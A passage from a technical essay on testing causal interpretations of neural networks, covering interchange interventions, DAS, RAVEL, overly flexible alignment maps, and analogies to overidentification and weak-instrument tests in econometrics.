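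Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They scored performance on a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. A hypothesis about what three attention heads contribute to the output recovered 93%. Adding claims about how those heads get their information lowered this to 72%, because the more specific hypothesis permitted more replacements, some of which hurt performance. For a second network, which continues repeated patterns in text, an initial hypothesis recovered 35% and a revised one recovered 86%. The hypothesis was revised in response to the test, so the 86% partly reflects fitting to the test.

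Redwood Research also said that the method can fail to reject a false hypothesis. It cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data, because they permit the same replacements. But the test is hard to pass. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) are not fully faithful by this standard, although they improve substantially on earlier ones. In early results, even one of the test's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than the more common test of replacing irrelevant states with their averages.

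A recent successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), applies a stricter version of the idea to a network's weights. It splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 matter at any one position in a text. It requires that the rest can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Only removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one alone changes it.

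Bushnaq and colleagues could not try every combination of removals, so they sampled combinations at random and also used an optimizer to search for harmful ones. Under random removals, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. The optimizer found much more harmful combinations, with a divergence from the original model's output of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They don't think that complete robustness to such a search is necessarily desirable. Still, the constraints in a random sample can be far easier to satisfy than others that the same claim implies.

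### One attribute changes and the others stay

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) combines both kinds of constraint in a benchmark about facts. When a language model reads "Paris", it retrieves the city's country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain subspace of the hidden state holds the continent. Swapping that subspace from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should then make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that people in Paris speak French.

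The benchmark's overall score is the average of two scores, "Cause" and "Iso" (short for isolation). Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. Iso is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for a non-target attribute, averaged over all such attributes. An intervention that changes nothing would therefore score about 50% overall, with a Cause near 0% and an Iso near 100%.

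On Llama2-7B, for entities not seen in training, replacing the whole hidden state scored 40.5%, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, and DAS scored 56.5%. DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer. Swapping its continent subspace also changed the timezone 62% of the time, so a test of continents alone would have missed that the subspace carried other information. Huang and colleagues then added constraints to the training objective for swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. This version, multi-task DAS, scored 60.1%, the highest of the methods they compared.

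Later benchmarks have kept this design. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same pair of metrics to evaluate sparse autoencoders. MIB, a broader benchmark from 2025, includes the RAVEL task, and the question in half of its test pairs is about the attribute that the swap should change. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), replacing the whole state fails completely on these pairs because other attributes have to stay the same. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition that ranked ways of locating variables by how often swaps produced the expected change in behavior.

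Training on both kinds of constraint doesn't guarantee a good interpretation. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to look for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that represents a city's language, but the subspace it found had an IIA of only 14.3% on new pairs. Swaps worked about 98% of the time within a group of English-speaking cities and within a Spanish-speaking group, but mostly failed between languages. They conclude that the method isolated language partly by discarding most of the information about it.

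A few tests can identify a variable if each candidate predicts a different combination of change and no change. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) considers three variables that might determine where a robot reaches: a visual one, a semantic one and a geometric one, which is the target's location. Swapping the visual variable leaves the robot's target unchanged only if both scenes have the same layout. Swapping the semantic variable does so only if both instructions are the same, and swapping the geometric variable only if both targets are in the same place. Three comparisons, one for each condition, can produce eight patterns of change and no change. Only three of these match a variable, so the other five would count against all three candidates.

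### Joint swaps

Some false models satisfy every constraint that involves one site at a time. Suppose that site A feeds site B, that B normally copies A's value, and that both are 0 on the base. Let a and b be their values, and compare two hypotheses about the output:

- Hypothesis 1: output = a + b
- Hypothesis 2: output = a + b + a(b − a)

If we set A to 1, B copies it, and both hypotheses predict 2. If we set B to 1, A stays at 0, and both predict 1. They also agree when we set either site alone to any other value, because the extra term is zero whenever b = a or a = 0. To distinguish them, we have to set both sites. If we set A to 1 and hold B at 0, the hypotheses predict 1 and 0.

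This example is a simple case of a result by Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. If the output is a cubic polynomial in the values of two sites, it has 10 coefficients. When the connection between the sites is a straight line, single swaps determine only 7 combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30% undetermined. With five sites, single swaps determine 16 combinations out of 56, leaving 71% undetermined. They also show that the number of constraints is a poor guide to a test's strength. Swapping A while B responds gives as many constraints as swapping A while B stays fixed, but each test can reveal differences that the other misses.

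In 185 experiments on three trained language models, Kadu and colleagues found that single swaps always had at least some sensitivity to every cubic term. But in 171 of the experiments, the mean square of the hidden interaction was more than ten times larger under joint swaps than under single swaps.

A large gap between hypotheses doesn't mean that the network has a large interaction. In GPT-2 small's circuit for IOI, they measured how much the effect of one attention head changes when an earlier head also changes, while holding the later head's output at chosen values. Let Y(u, v) be the output with the earlier head set to u and the later head set to v, and let 0 stand for a head's ordinary value. The interaction is

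Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction is zero if the two effects add up. Single swaps generally don't supply all the terms needed to calculate it. In the median experiment, the interaction was 2.6% of the later head's typical effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also finds very small interactions in tasks where the two prompts are highly similar, but warns that single-component effects cannot reveal interactions where they exist.

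### Several outputs and the rank constraint

One swap can test several predictions if the network has several outputs. *PLOT* studies a network that adds two four-bit binary numbers and produces five output bits. Given 0101 (5) and 0010 (2), it should output 00111 (7), with no carry from the rightmost column. If a swap inserts a carry there, the high-level model predicts 01001 (9), so three output bits must change and the other two must stay the same. A site that affected only the next bit would satisfy some of these predictions and violate others.

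When the outputs are numbers, such as the network's scores for different answers, their sizes provide further constraints. Suppose that n swaps into the same base affect k outputs through a single number, m. Swap i changes m by aᵢ, and each unit of m changes output j by cⱼ. The effect of swap i on output j is then

Eᵢⱼ = aᵢcⱼ

Every row of the n-by-k effect matrix is a multiple of the same list, (c₁, …, cₖ), so the matrix has rank one. It has nk entries. The a's and c's are n + k unknown numbers, but one of them is redundant, because doubling every a and halving every c leaves all the products unchanged. Fitting therefore uses up n + k − 1 constraints, and the number left over is

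nk − (n + k − 1) = (n − 1)(k − 1)

For example, let three swaps change m by 1, 2 and 3, and let each unit of m add 2 to the first output and 3 to the second:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Ratio | Output 2 with a violation | Ratio with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Swap 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Swap 3 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 9 | 1.5 |

The second and third ratios must both equal the first, which gives (3 − 1)(2 − 1) = 2 surplus constraints. In the violation, the second swap also carries some other information that adds 1 to the second output. The determinant of the first two rows is then 2 × 7 − 3 × 4 = 2 instead of zero, so the matrix has rank two.

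The Sargan test checks a constraint of the same form. Lane and Windmeijer use a rank version, in which the matrix columns are the effects on the outcome and on the cause. Three instruments and one cause give a 3-by-2 matrix that should have rank one, which again implies two surplus constraints. For c variables instead of one, the rank should be c, and an n-by-k matrix has (n − c)(k − c) surplus constraints. Setting n to the number of instruments m and k to c + 1 gives the Sargan test's usual m − c.

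In the network, a second output takes the place of the measured cause. If the researcher can also read m from the hidden state, the changes in m form an additional column, and the example becomes a 3-by-3 matrix with four surplus constraints.

A rank of one shows that the effects depend on a single number, but not what that number means. On a fixed base, a site that held p would satisfy the constraint just as well as one that held o4. The constraint is also uninformative if DAS swaps a single direction and the effects are linear. Every swap into a given base then changes the hidden state by some multiple of that direction, so the effects have rank one even if the direction is meaningless. The constraint is therefore useful mainly when the swap replaces a larger state that supposedly carries only one relevant number. It also requires the effects to be linear in that number. On a fixed base,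 this is always true for a true-or-false variable because it has only two values, but it may not be true for a variable with many values.

### Where the analogy is inexact

Instruments were invented to solve the problem of confounding, but economists still worry about confounders because they usually don't decide who gets which value of an instrument. In a network, the researcher assigns the swaps, so no hidden factor can influence both the choice of source and the output.

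The data are also much better. A swap takes one run of the network, and repeating it gives the same result apart from rounding, which matters only for very small effects. Kadu and colleagues reran their interaction measurements in a different order and batch size to measure how much the results varied. All 281 measurements for heads in the IOI circuit were more than ten times this variation, compared with only 111 of 268 for comparison heads with no known role in the task. They therefore left the comparison between the two groups unresolved.

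Exclusion can still fail, because choosing a source at random does not control what the swapped state contains. For example, the continent subspace that also changed timezones violates exclusion. A swap can also create a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing a subspace changed behavior through a dormant pathway rather than the one that carried the feature.

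Relevance can also fail. In the logic puzzle, 40 of the 64 swaps do not change o4, and another 12 change it when o3 already determines the answer. These swaps are the counterpart of weak instruments, although some can still rule out a rival claim that predicts a change.

This shifts the main cause of low power from noisy estimates to the choice of pairs. In the scholarship example, noise hid the bad instrument, and a larger sample would have exposed it. In the logic puzzle, if the site holds p, ten pairs drawn at random from the 64 have a 98% chance of including at least one that contradicts the claim about o4. But a researcher might test only pairs in which o2 is true, o3 is false, and the base and source differ in o1. This is a natural choice because it changes one fact at a time and always flips the answer. Both claims predict the same output for every such pair, so the test has no power,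 no matter how many different puzzles it includes.

### The argument from many constraints

The argument that many constraints expose false interpretations has four premises:

1. Fitting the alignment map leaves surplus constraints.
2. The tested swaps are strong enough to show a difference between the interpretation and its rivals.
3. A false high-level model violates at least one tested constraint.
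4. A violated constraint counts against the interpretation.

If all four are true, a false interpretation will fail somewhere, and the researcher will know what the failure means. A long run of successful swaps is then good evidence for the interpretation.

Surplus constraints are needed for the same reason as in econometrics, where a model with one instrument and one cause always fits perfectly. A sufficiently flexible alignment map could also guarantee a fit in a network, in which case thousands of successful swaps would show only that the map was flexible.

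Strong swaps matter because researchers can choose only between hypotheses that their experiments separate. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot tell apart. It compares them to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, researchers can tell o4 and p apart by testing the 20 separating pairs.

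A false model can still pass swaps that are strong against known rivals. Suppose the site holds o1 and o2 separately, and later layers combine them. Swapping the site then has exactly the same effect as swapping o4, for all 64 pairs. The claim that the site holds a finished value of o4 therefore satisfies all these constraints, even though it is false. The Sargan test has the same problem when two instruments have ratios that are wrong by the same amount.

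The last premise is that a failed swap does not show whether the high-level model or the alignment map is wrong, because each prediction depends on both. Li and colleagues found a partial match for o4 at a site in layer 5, in addition to the near-perfect match in layer 7. A researcher who had tested only the layer 5 site could have rejected the and-first model, even though the network uses it.

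## Alignment maps flexible enough to fit any constraint

The argument from many constraints assumes that fitting the alignment map leaves some constraints over. In econometrics, researchers can check the equivalent assumption by counting. With as many instruments as causes, the two-stage least squares estimate simplifies to

b = (ZᵀX)⁻¹Zᵀy

and the products of the instruments and the residuals then sum to

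Zᵀ(y − Xb) = Zᵀy − ZᵀX(ZᵀX)⁻¹Zᵀy = 0

This is why J is always zero in an exactly identified model. Economists wouldn't present that zero as evidence, because having only as many instruments as parameters guarantees it.

An alignment map can also be flexible enough to fit every constraint, leaving none to test the claim, and researchers can't detect this with a simple count. The resulting IIA of 100% looks like a success.

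### A proof that any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen whenever the alignment map may take any invertible form. An invertible map translates each hidden state into a new set of coordinates and back again without loss, so a researcher can translate a state, swap some of the coordinates, and translate the result back. The rotations in DAS are a small subset of these maps. The theorem covers every algorithm that solves a task and every network that solves it too. There is always an invertible map under which all the interchange interventions come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that five conditions hold:

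- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each high-level variable its own place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
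- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability one, though it may seem the most demanding. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

The logic puzzle illustrates the proof. Suppose there is just one puzzle for each of the table's eight rows, numbered 1 to 8, and we want to "show" that a site holds o4. We choose a map that sends the site's state on puzzle n to the coordinates (n, n), and we say that the first coordinate holds o4. In a sense it does, because the puzzle's number determines o4, along with everything else about the puzzle.

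Swapping the first coordinate from source s into base b gives the point (s, b). If s and b differ, no puzzle produces this point, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it translates back to. We pick one that makes the network give the answer the and-first model predicts for this swap. The third condition ensures that such a state exists. Because networks are continuous, infinitely many nearby states give the same answer, so each point can have its own. If s and b are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the network gives its ordinary answer, which is correct because the network solves the task.

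There are 56 points where s and b differ, so we have 56 free choices for 56 constraints. This corresponds to an exactly identified model, and the IIA is 100% whatever the network does internally. To "show" that the site holds p, we would only have to change our choices for the 20 separating pairs. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It works even for an endless list of inputs because there are always more real numbers than inputs.

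*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not tell us where the network represents each high-level variable. In the construction above, that question has no useful answer because each coordinate identifies the whole puzzle.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could find it with a limited amount of data. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran experiments with three classes of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks out a set of neurons for each variable. The orthogonal map rotates the hidden state, as in DAS. The most flexible class consists of reversible networks, or RevNets, which are neural networks that can also run backward. A RevNet layer splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

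u′ = u + F(v) and v′ = v + G(u′)

F and G can be as complicated as we like, because we can always recover the inputs by subtraction, first v = v′ − G(u′) and then u = u′ − F(v). Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

The first task was hierarchical equality. The input is four random vectors, and the network must classify whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned the task almost perfectly. The hypothesis tested was that it computes the two equalities separately. With orthogonal maps, this hypothesis had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which could suggest that the network no longer used those variables by the third layer. With RevNets, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed this apparent evidence about location.

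They then repeated the search on an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible RevNet still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, on a task where guessing scores about 50%.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. Their high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested it on four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. Yet with an eight-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialized models of all four sizes.

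For the largest model, they also tracked IIA through training. The model began to get the task right at around step 3,000, but the eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA from the start. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and orthogonal maps came close only at the end. The flexible map's score was therefore almost no evidence of whether the model could do the task, let alone of how it did it.

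An appendix contains what may be the most useful experiment, because it has a known right answer. The task combines three facts, a, b and c, and there are two equivalent formulas for it, as in the logic puzzle: "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate variables of the first formula in its second layer, and another to do the same for the second formula. They then tested both claims on both networks:

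| Formula the network was trained to follow | True claim, orthogonal map | False claim, orthogonal map | False claim, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | about 100% | about 75% | almost the same as the true claim |
| b and (a or c) | about 100% | about 65% | 100% |

With orthogonal maps, the test could tell the true claim from the false one. With RevNets, it had practically no power.

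### The hypothesis that stayed near 50%

Even the RevNets failed to fit one hypothesis about hierarchical equality, in which the network copies the first vector to a site and compares it with the second vector later. IIA stayed around 50% for all three classes of map, which seems to contradict the theorem.

Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the size of their RevNet, which could match the hypothesis on a small set of swaps but was too small to match it on all of them. When they trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, its IIA on those swaps was over 99%. When they trained it on 1,280,000, its IIA never exceeded 55%, even on the training swaps.

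They also checked whether the network had lost the first vector. Among 1,280,000 random inputs, no two produced the same hidden state, so the information was still there, but hard to read. In the third layer, the closest two states with the same pair of equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest two with different values. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The network had kept states with different equality values far apart and encoded everything else about the input in tiny differences.

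So even a flexible map can leave surplus constraints if a hypothesis needs information that the network has nearly discarded. This protection is weak because most serious rivals, such as o4 and p, use the same few facts, and a network that solves the task has to keep those facts readable until it uses them.

### Why fresh pairs do not help

All the main scores above come from held-out data, so overfitting does not explain them. For hierarchical equality, the test set contained 10,000 swaps not used to fit the map. For the language models, no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets.

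Testing on held-out pairs would expose the lookup table in the proof, but not a map that has learned to do the computation itself. Suppose an untrained network's hidden state contains all six tokens of a logic puzzle in scrambled form. A flexible map could unscramble them, compute o4, and put the result in its first coordinate. After the swap, it could translate the coordinates back into whichever hidden state makes the network answer "true" or "false" as required. Such a map would work on any number of new puzzles because it would have learned a correct general rule, even though the network doesn't implement that rule.

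The same thing happens with the college instrument. The wrong estimate of 3 would predict a new sample perfectly, because the direct effect of living in a college town would still be present in that sample.

Changing the test's content sometimes works better. Sutter and colleagues repeated the language model experiment using training and test sets with no names in common. They could no longer align the untrained model, even with complex maps. For the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored 100%, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. The untrained model's map had evidently learned something about particular names, while the trained model represented the order of names in a way that generalized to new ones.

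Testing on new content doesn't always reveal the problem, though. In the hierarchical equality task, the vectors are random draws from a continuous range, so practically every test vector is new to the map. The untrained network still scored over 80%, presumably because the map had learned to compare vectors in general.

### Counting the parameters of a subspace

Subtraction does not give the number of surplus constraints for DAS, even when we count the free parameters exactly. A matrix R that selects k directions in a d-dimensional hidden state has dk entries. The columns must have length one and be perpendicular to each other, which removes k(k + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Turning the columns within the same subspace doesn't affect the swap, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. The number of free parameters is therefore

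dk − k(k + 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 = k(d − k)

Specifying one direction in GPT-2 small takes 767 parameters, and specifying eight dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 × 4,088 = 32,704. In their language model experiments, Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the dimensions. For the largest Pythia model, that is 512 out of 1,024, which takes 262,144 parameters. They trained on a million swaps, so by subtraction an orthogonal map would seem to leave over 700,000 surplus constraints.

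This number doesn't mean much, partly because many swaps repeat the same constraint. If the state at a site depends only on which of the eight rows a puzzle belongs to, a million pairs of puzzles contain just 64 different constraints, far fewer than 767.

A constraint on a true-or-false answer is also much weaker than an equation, because it only requires some number to fall on the right side of a threshold. A single parameter can satisfy any number of such constraints if the model depends on it in a sufficiently nonlinear way. The standard example is sin(ωx), evaluated at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any finite list of pluses and minuses, some ω gives the function those signs at these points.

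The parameter count can also overstate how much a map can fit. At a site the network ignores, a map with 767 parameters cannot satisfy even one constraint that requires the answer to change. How much a map can fit depends on what the later layers do with the states it produces. The practical way to measure a map's flexibility is to fit it to claims we know are false.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

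Most researchers already use linear maps, and the experiment with the two formulas suggests that this leaves real surplus constraints. But the restriction needs a justification, because it assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces (the linear representation hypothesis). There is evidence against this hypothesis in some cases, including recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. If a network stores o4 nonlinearly, the test may reject a true claim with a linear map, but allowing more flexible maps to avoid this may make it accept false claims.

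Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers who trained probes on hidden states had the same argument years earlier. They proposed measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, or penalizing a probe for the length of its description, but never agreed on an answer. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to think the variable has a linear form.

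Even linear maps can be too flexible. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how such a map can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state records the gender of a sentence's subject (−3 for "man", 3 for "woman") and doesn't affect the verb. Another coordinate makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so this second coordinate is −1 for both.

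| | Gender coordinate | Verb coordinate | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "man" | −3 | −1 | singular |
| Source, "woman" | 3 | −1 | singular |
| Base after swapping the diagonal direction | 0 | 2 | plural |

The swap uses the direction halfway between the two axes. The source and base differ by 6 in gender, so the swap changes each coordinate by 3, which makes the verb plural. Swapping from "man" into "woman" keeps the verb singular. These results fit the absurd claim that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

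A rotation is enough in this example because the gender signal is strong. With gender values of −1 and 1, the swap would move the verb coordinate only to 0. A general linear map can stretch a weak signal enough to work. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection whenever the two directions exist and the states cluster tightly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

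The experiments allowed a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which adds at most four parameters. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb on held-out sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the target variable records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching over rotations had failed to find this variable, but searching over the slightly larger class of maps found a version that worked on held-out sums.

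The network barely used the two-dimensional subspace that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found. Llama normally solved 99.1% of the sums, and it still solved 98.8% after they removed the subspace. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so removing the one they found may have had some effect. But if the network had depended on that subspace for the carry, removing it should have ruined many more sums. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. They also found that they could connect the same carry signal to changes in the answer other than 10, which suggests that the map supplied the connection.

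The problem was visible in a plot of the two coordinates. The direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For the grammatical number of the subject, a feature the network actually uses, the two directions could line up.

### Random networks and control tasks

A researcher can measure a map's flexibility by running the same search where it should fail. The simplest such test uses a network with random weights, as Geiger and colleagues did when they introduced DAS. If a claim scores 100% on both the trained network and the random one, its score on the trained network is not evidence for the claim.

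A low score on the random network is less informative. Training creates many directions that separate inputs and many that steer the output, and a map can connect them in the way just described. A random network may have few of these directions, so a false claim could fail there and still pass on the trained network. The comparison can also go wrong in the opposite direction, since training lowered the scores of the two smallest Pythia models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' hidden states had become harder for the map to read late in training.

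Control tasks avoid some of this by keeping the trained network and changing the claim. Hewitt and Liang introduced them for probes in 2019. A researcher replaces the correct labels with arbitrary ones and trains the same kind of probe on them. If it learns the arbitrary labels just as well, its success must come from its own capacity. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts adapted the idea to interventions in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark based on grammatical tasks. The result to report is then the score on the real task minus the score on the control.

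The claim about gender and verbs amounts to a control task, and the map fit it, which is a reason for caution about other results from the same class of maps. But a map that can't fit a control task might still fit a plausible false claim. An arbitrary assignment of labels may be much harder to fit than p, which is built from the same three facts as o4. The networks trained on known formulas provide a more relevant baseline, because the false claims tested on them scored 65% to 75% with orthogonal maps. A score of 75% on a similar task would therefore be no evidence for a claim, while a score near 100% would be considerable evidence.

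### One frozen map on new tasks

Another remedy is to fit the map once, freeze it, and use it to make predictions about tasks and outputs that weren't used to fit it. Every such prediction is a surplus constraint, however flexible the map is.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, published a month after the theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see the current debate about networks as a return of an older one in philosophy. In the 1960s, philosophers proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's steps. A series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many of them that this was too lax, since almost any system would qualify for almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction.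 Sutter and colleagues agree that generalization should matter, citing their own experiment with new names.

For the carry variable, a researcher could freeze the map fitted to sums such as 27 + 64, then use it to make the swap while the model answers whether adding the two numbers involves a carry. The reply should change if the swap changes the carry, but there is no reason for it to change if the swap only moves numerical answers up or down by 10. Feucht and colleagues did something similar when they copied a state from questions about months into plain addition problems, where a position on a twelve-month circle would not have helped.

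The real variable and the imitation must have different effects on the new task. A frozen map that links gender to verbs would probably work equally well for "is" and "are" or for "has" and "have", because the same direction may control all of them. Transferring the map from one verb to another would add thousands of constraints but little power to distinguish the real variable from the imitation.

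### When more constraints weaken the test

Econometricians also learned that adding constraints can make an overidentification test worse. In *On Testing Overidentifying Restrictions in Dynamic Panel Data Models*, Bowsher (2000) studied models of data that follow the same people or firms for several years. In these models, last year's outcome affects this year's, and researchers use outcomes from earlier years as instruments. More years of data provide more instruments and therefore more constraints. With T years, there are (T − 1)(T − 2)/2 constraints, which is 6 for five years, 28 for nine and 91 for fifteen.

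Bowsher simulated 5,000 data sets with 100 individuals and 15 years. The model assumes that random shocks in different years are unrelated. In half of the comparison this was true, and in the other half 30% of each shock carried over to the next year, which made the instruments invalid. The test was supposed to reject a true model 10% of the time. Bowsher then reduced the number of constraints by leaving out instruments from the more distant past:

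| Oldest instrument, in years before the outcome | Constraints | Rejections when the model is true | Rejections when the model is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 7 | 63 | 2.4% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 46 | 5.1% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 25 | 8.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 13 | 7.3% | 7.6% |

With all 91 constraints, the test never rejected anything. With 25, it rejected the false model nine times out of ten. With 13, it lost its power again, because the remaining constraints could only detect changes over time in the effect of last year's outcome, and that effect was constant. The best test kept the constraints the flaw would violate and dropped most of the others.

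Part of the trouble is that the researcher has to estimate the covariance matrix in the J statistic, which has 4,186 different entries for 91 constraints, from only 100 individuals. But even with 200 individuals and a smaller flaw, when the test rejected true models at about the right rate for any number of constraints, its power rose from 39% to 79% when Bowsher cut the constraints from 91 to 25. Each additional constraint adds noise to the statistic and raises the critical value, whether or not it helps to detect the flaw.

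Roodman (2009) warned applied economists that p-values implausibly close to 1 are a symptom of this problem. A p-value is the probability that a true model would produce a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Even a true model should give a p-value above 0.99 only once in a hundred tests, so a p-value near 1 suggests that the test has stopped working. A 100% IIA on an untrained language model is a similar warning. Bowsher proposed checking for the problem directly by adding an instrument known to be invalid and seeing whether the test rejects. A control task has the same purpose.

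The difficulty with the covariance matrix doesn't apply to networks, because swaps have almost no noise and IIA doesn't use one. If the map is fixed and the researcher requires every prediction to hold, extra constraints can never make it easier for a false claim to pass. But researchers usually report an average and accept scores below 100%, and an average can hide a flaw among irrelevant constraints. If a site holds p, the claim that it holds o4 fails on 20 of the 64 pairs and scores 69%. Adding 576 pairs for which the two claims predict the same output would raise its score to 97%, though it would still fail on the same 20 pairs.

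## Weak interventions and low power

A rigid alignment map leaves surplus constraints, but a false claim can still pass if the tested swaps hardly distinguish it from the truth. Econometricians have the same problem with weak instruments, which barely move the cause. Andrews, Stock and Sun (2019), in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, warn that weak instruments make the usual estimates and tests unreliable. With weak instruments, an overidentification test can pass a false model or reject a true one.

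### A strong bad instrument and a weak good one

Suppose again that a year of schooling really adds $2 an hour to wages. The scholarship still adds 2 years of schooling, but this time it also impresses employers, which adds $2 an hour directly. Winners therefore earn $6 an hour more than losers, and the ratio is 3.

The second instrument is a letter, sent to people at random, that reminds them of a college's enrollment deadline. It affects wages only through schooling, so it is valid. But it adds only a tenth of a year of schooling on average, and therefore raises wages by only $0.20 an hour. Dividing the wage effect by the schooling effect gives the correct answer, $2 an hour per year of schooling.

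With standard errors of 0.1 for both effects on wages, the test compares the ratios 3 and 2. If we ignore the error in the effects on schooling, the standard error of a ratio is 0.1 divided by the instrument's effect on schooling. That is 0.05 for the scholarship and 1 for the letter. For two uncorrelated instruments, Q simplifies to

Q = (difference between the ratios)² / (sum of their squared standard errors)

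which is 1² / (0.05² + 1²), or about 1.0. The critical value is 3.84, so the test passes. The letter's ratio is so imprecise that it is compatible with 3 as well as with 2.

If an offer of free tuition replaces the letter and adds a full year of schooling and $2 an hour, the ratio is still 2, but its standard error falls to 0.1 and Q rises to 80.

| | Scholarship and letter | Scholarship and free tuition |
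|---|---|---|
| Effects on schooling | 2 and 0.1 | 2 and 1 |
| Effects on wages | 6 and 0.2 | 6 and 2 |
| Ratios | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Estimate b (the truth is 2) | 2.998 | 2.8 |
| Q | 1.0 | 80 |
| Result | passes | fails |

The scholarship is equally invalid in both columns. In the first column, the estimate is almost exactly the scholarship's wrong ratio, because each instrument's weight is proportional to its squared effect on schooling, which is 4 for the scholarship and 0.01 for the good instrument. The good instrument is too weak to correct the estimate or to show that it is wrong.

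If the researcher repeated the study many times with the letter, the test would reject only about 17% of the time. To raise its power to 80%, the researcher would need about eight times as many people. A stronger scholarship wouldn't help, because the letter's ratio would be as imprecise as before. Even if the scholarship's ratio had no error, Q would still be only 1.

### The first-stage F statistic

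Economists can check for this problem because they observe how much each instrument changes the cause. They usually use the first-stage F statistic, which tests whether the instruments have any effect on the cause. For a single instrument, it is the squared ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error. If the effects on schooling also have standard errors of 0.1, F is 400 for the scholarship and 1 for the letter.

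Few economists reported this number before the 1990s. Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, found 18 articles in the *American Economic Review* from 1988 to 1992 that used two-stage least squares, and none reported it. Their impression was that values below 10 were common.

The modern theory of weak instruments also began with this paper. Older theory assumed that the instruments' effects on the cause stay fixed as the sample grows. F then grows without limit, so any instrument with an effect eventually becomes strong. Staiger and Stock instead let the effects shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, which keeps F at about the same level. Under this assumption, the two-stage least squares estimate does not converge to the true effect as the sample grows, and the overidentification statistic no longer follows a chi-squared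 distribution.

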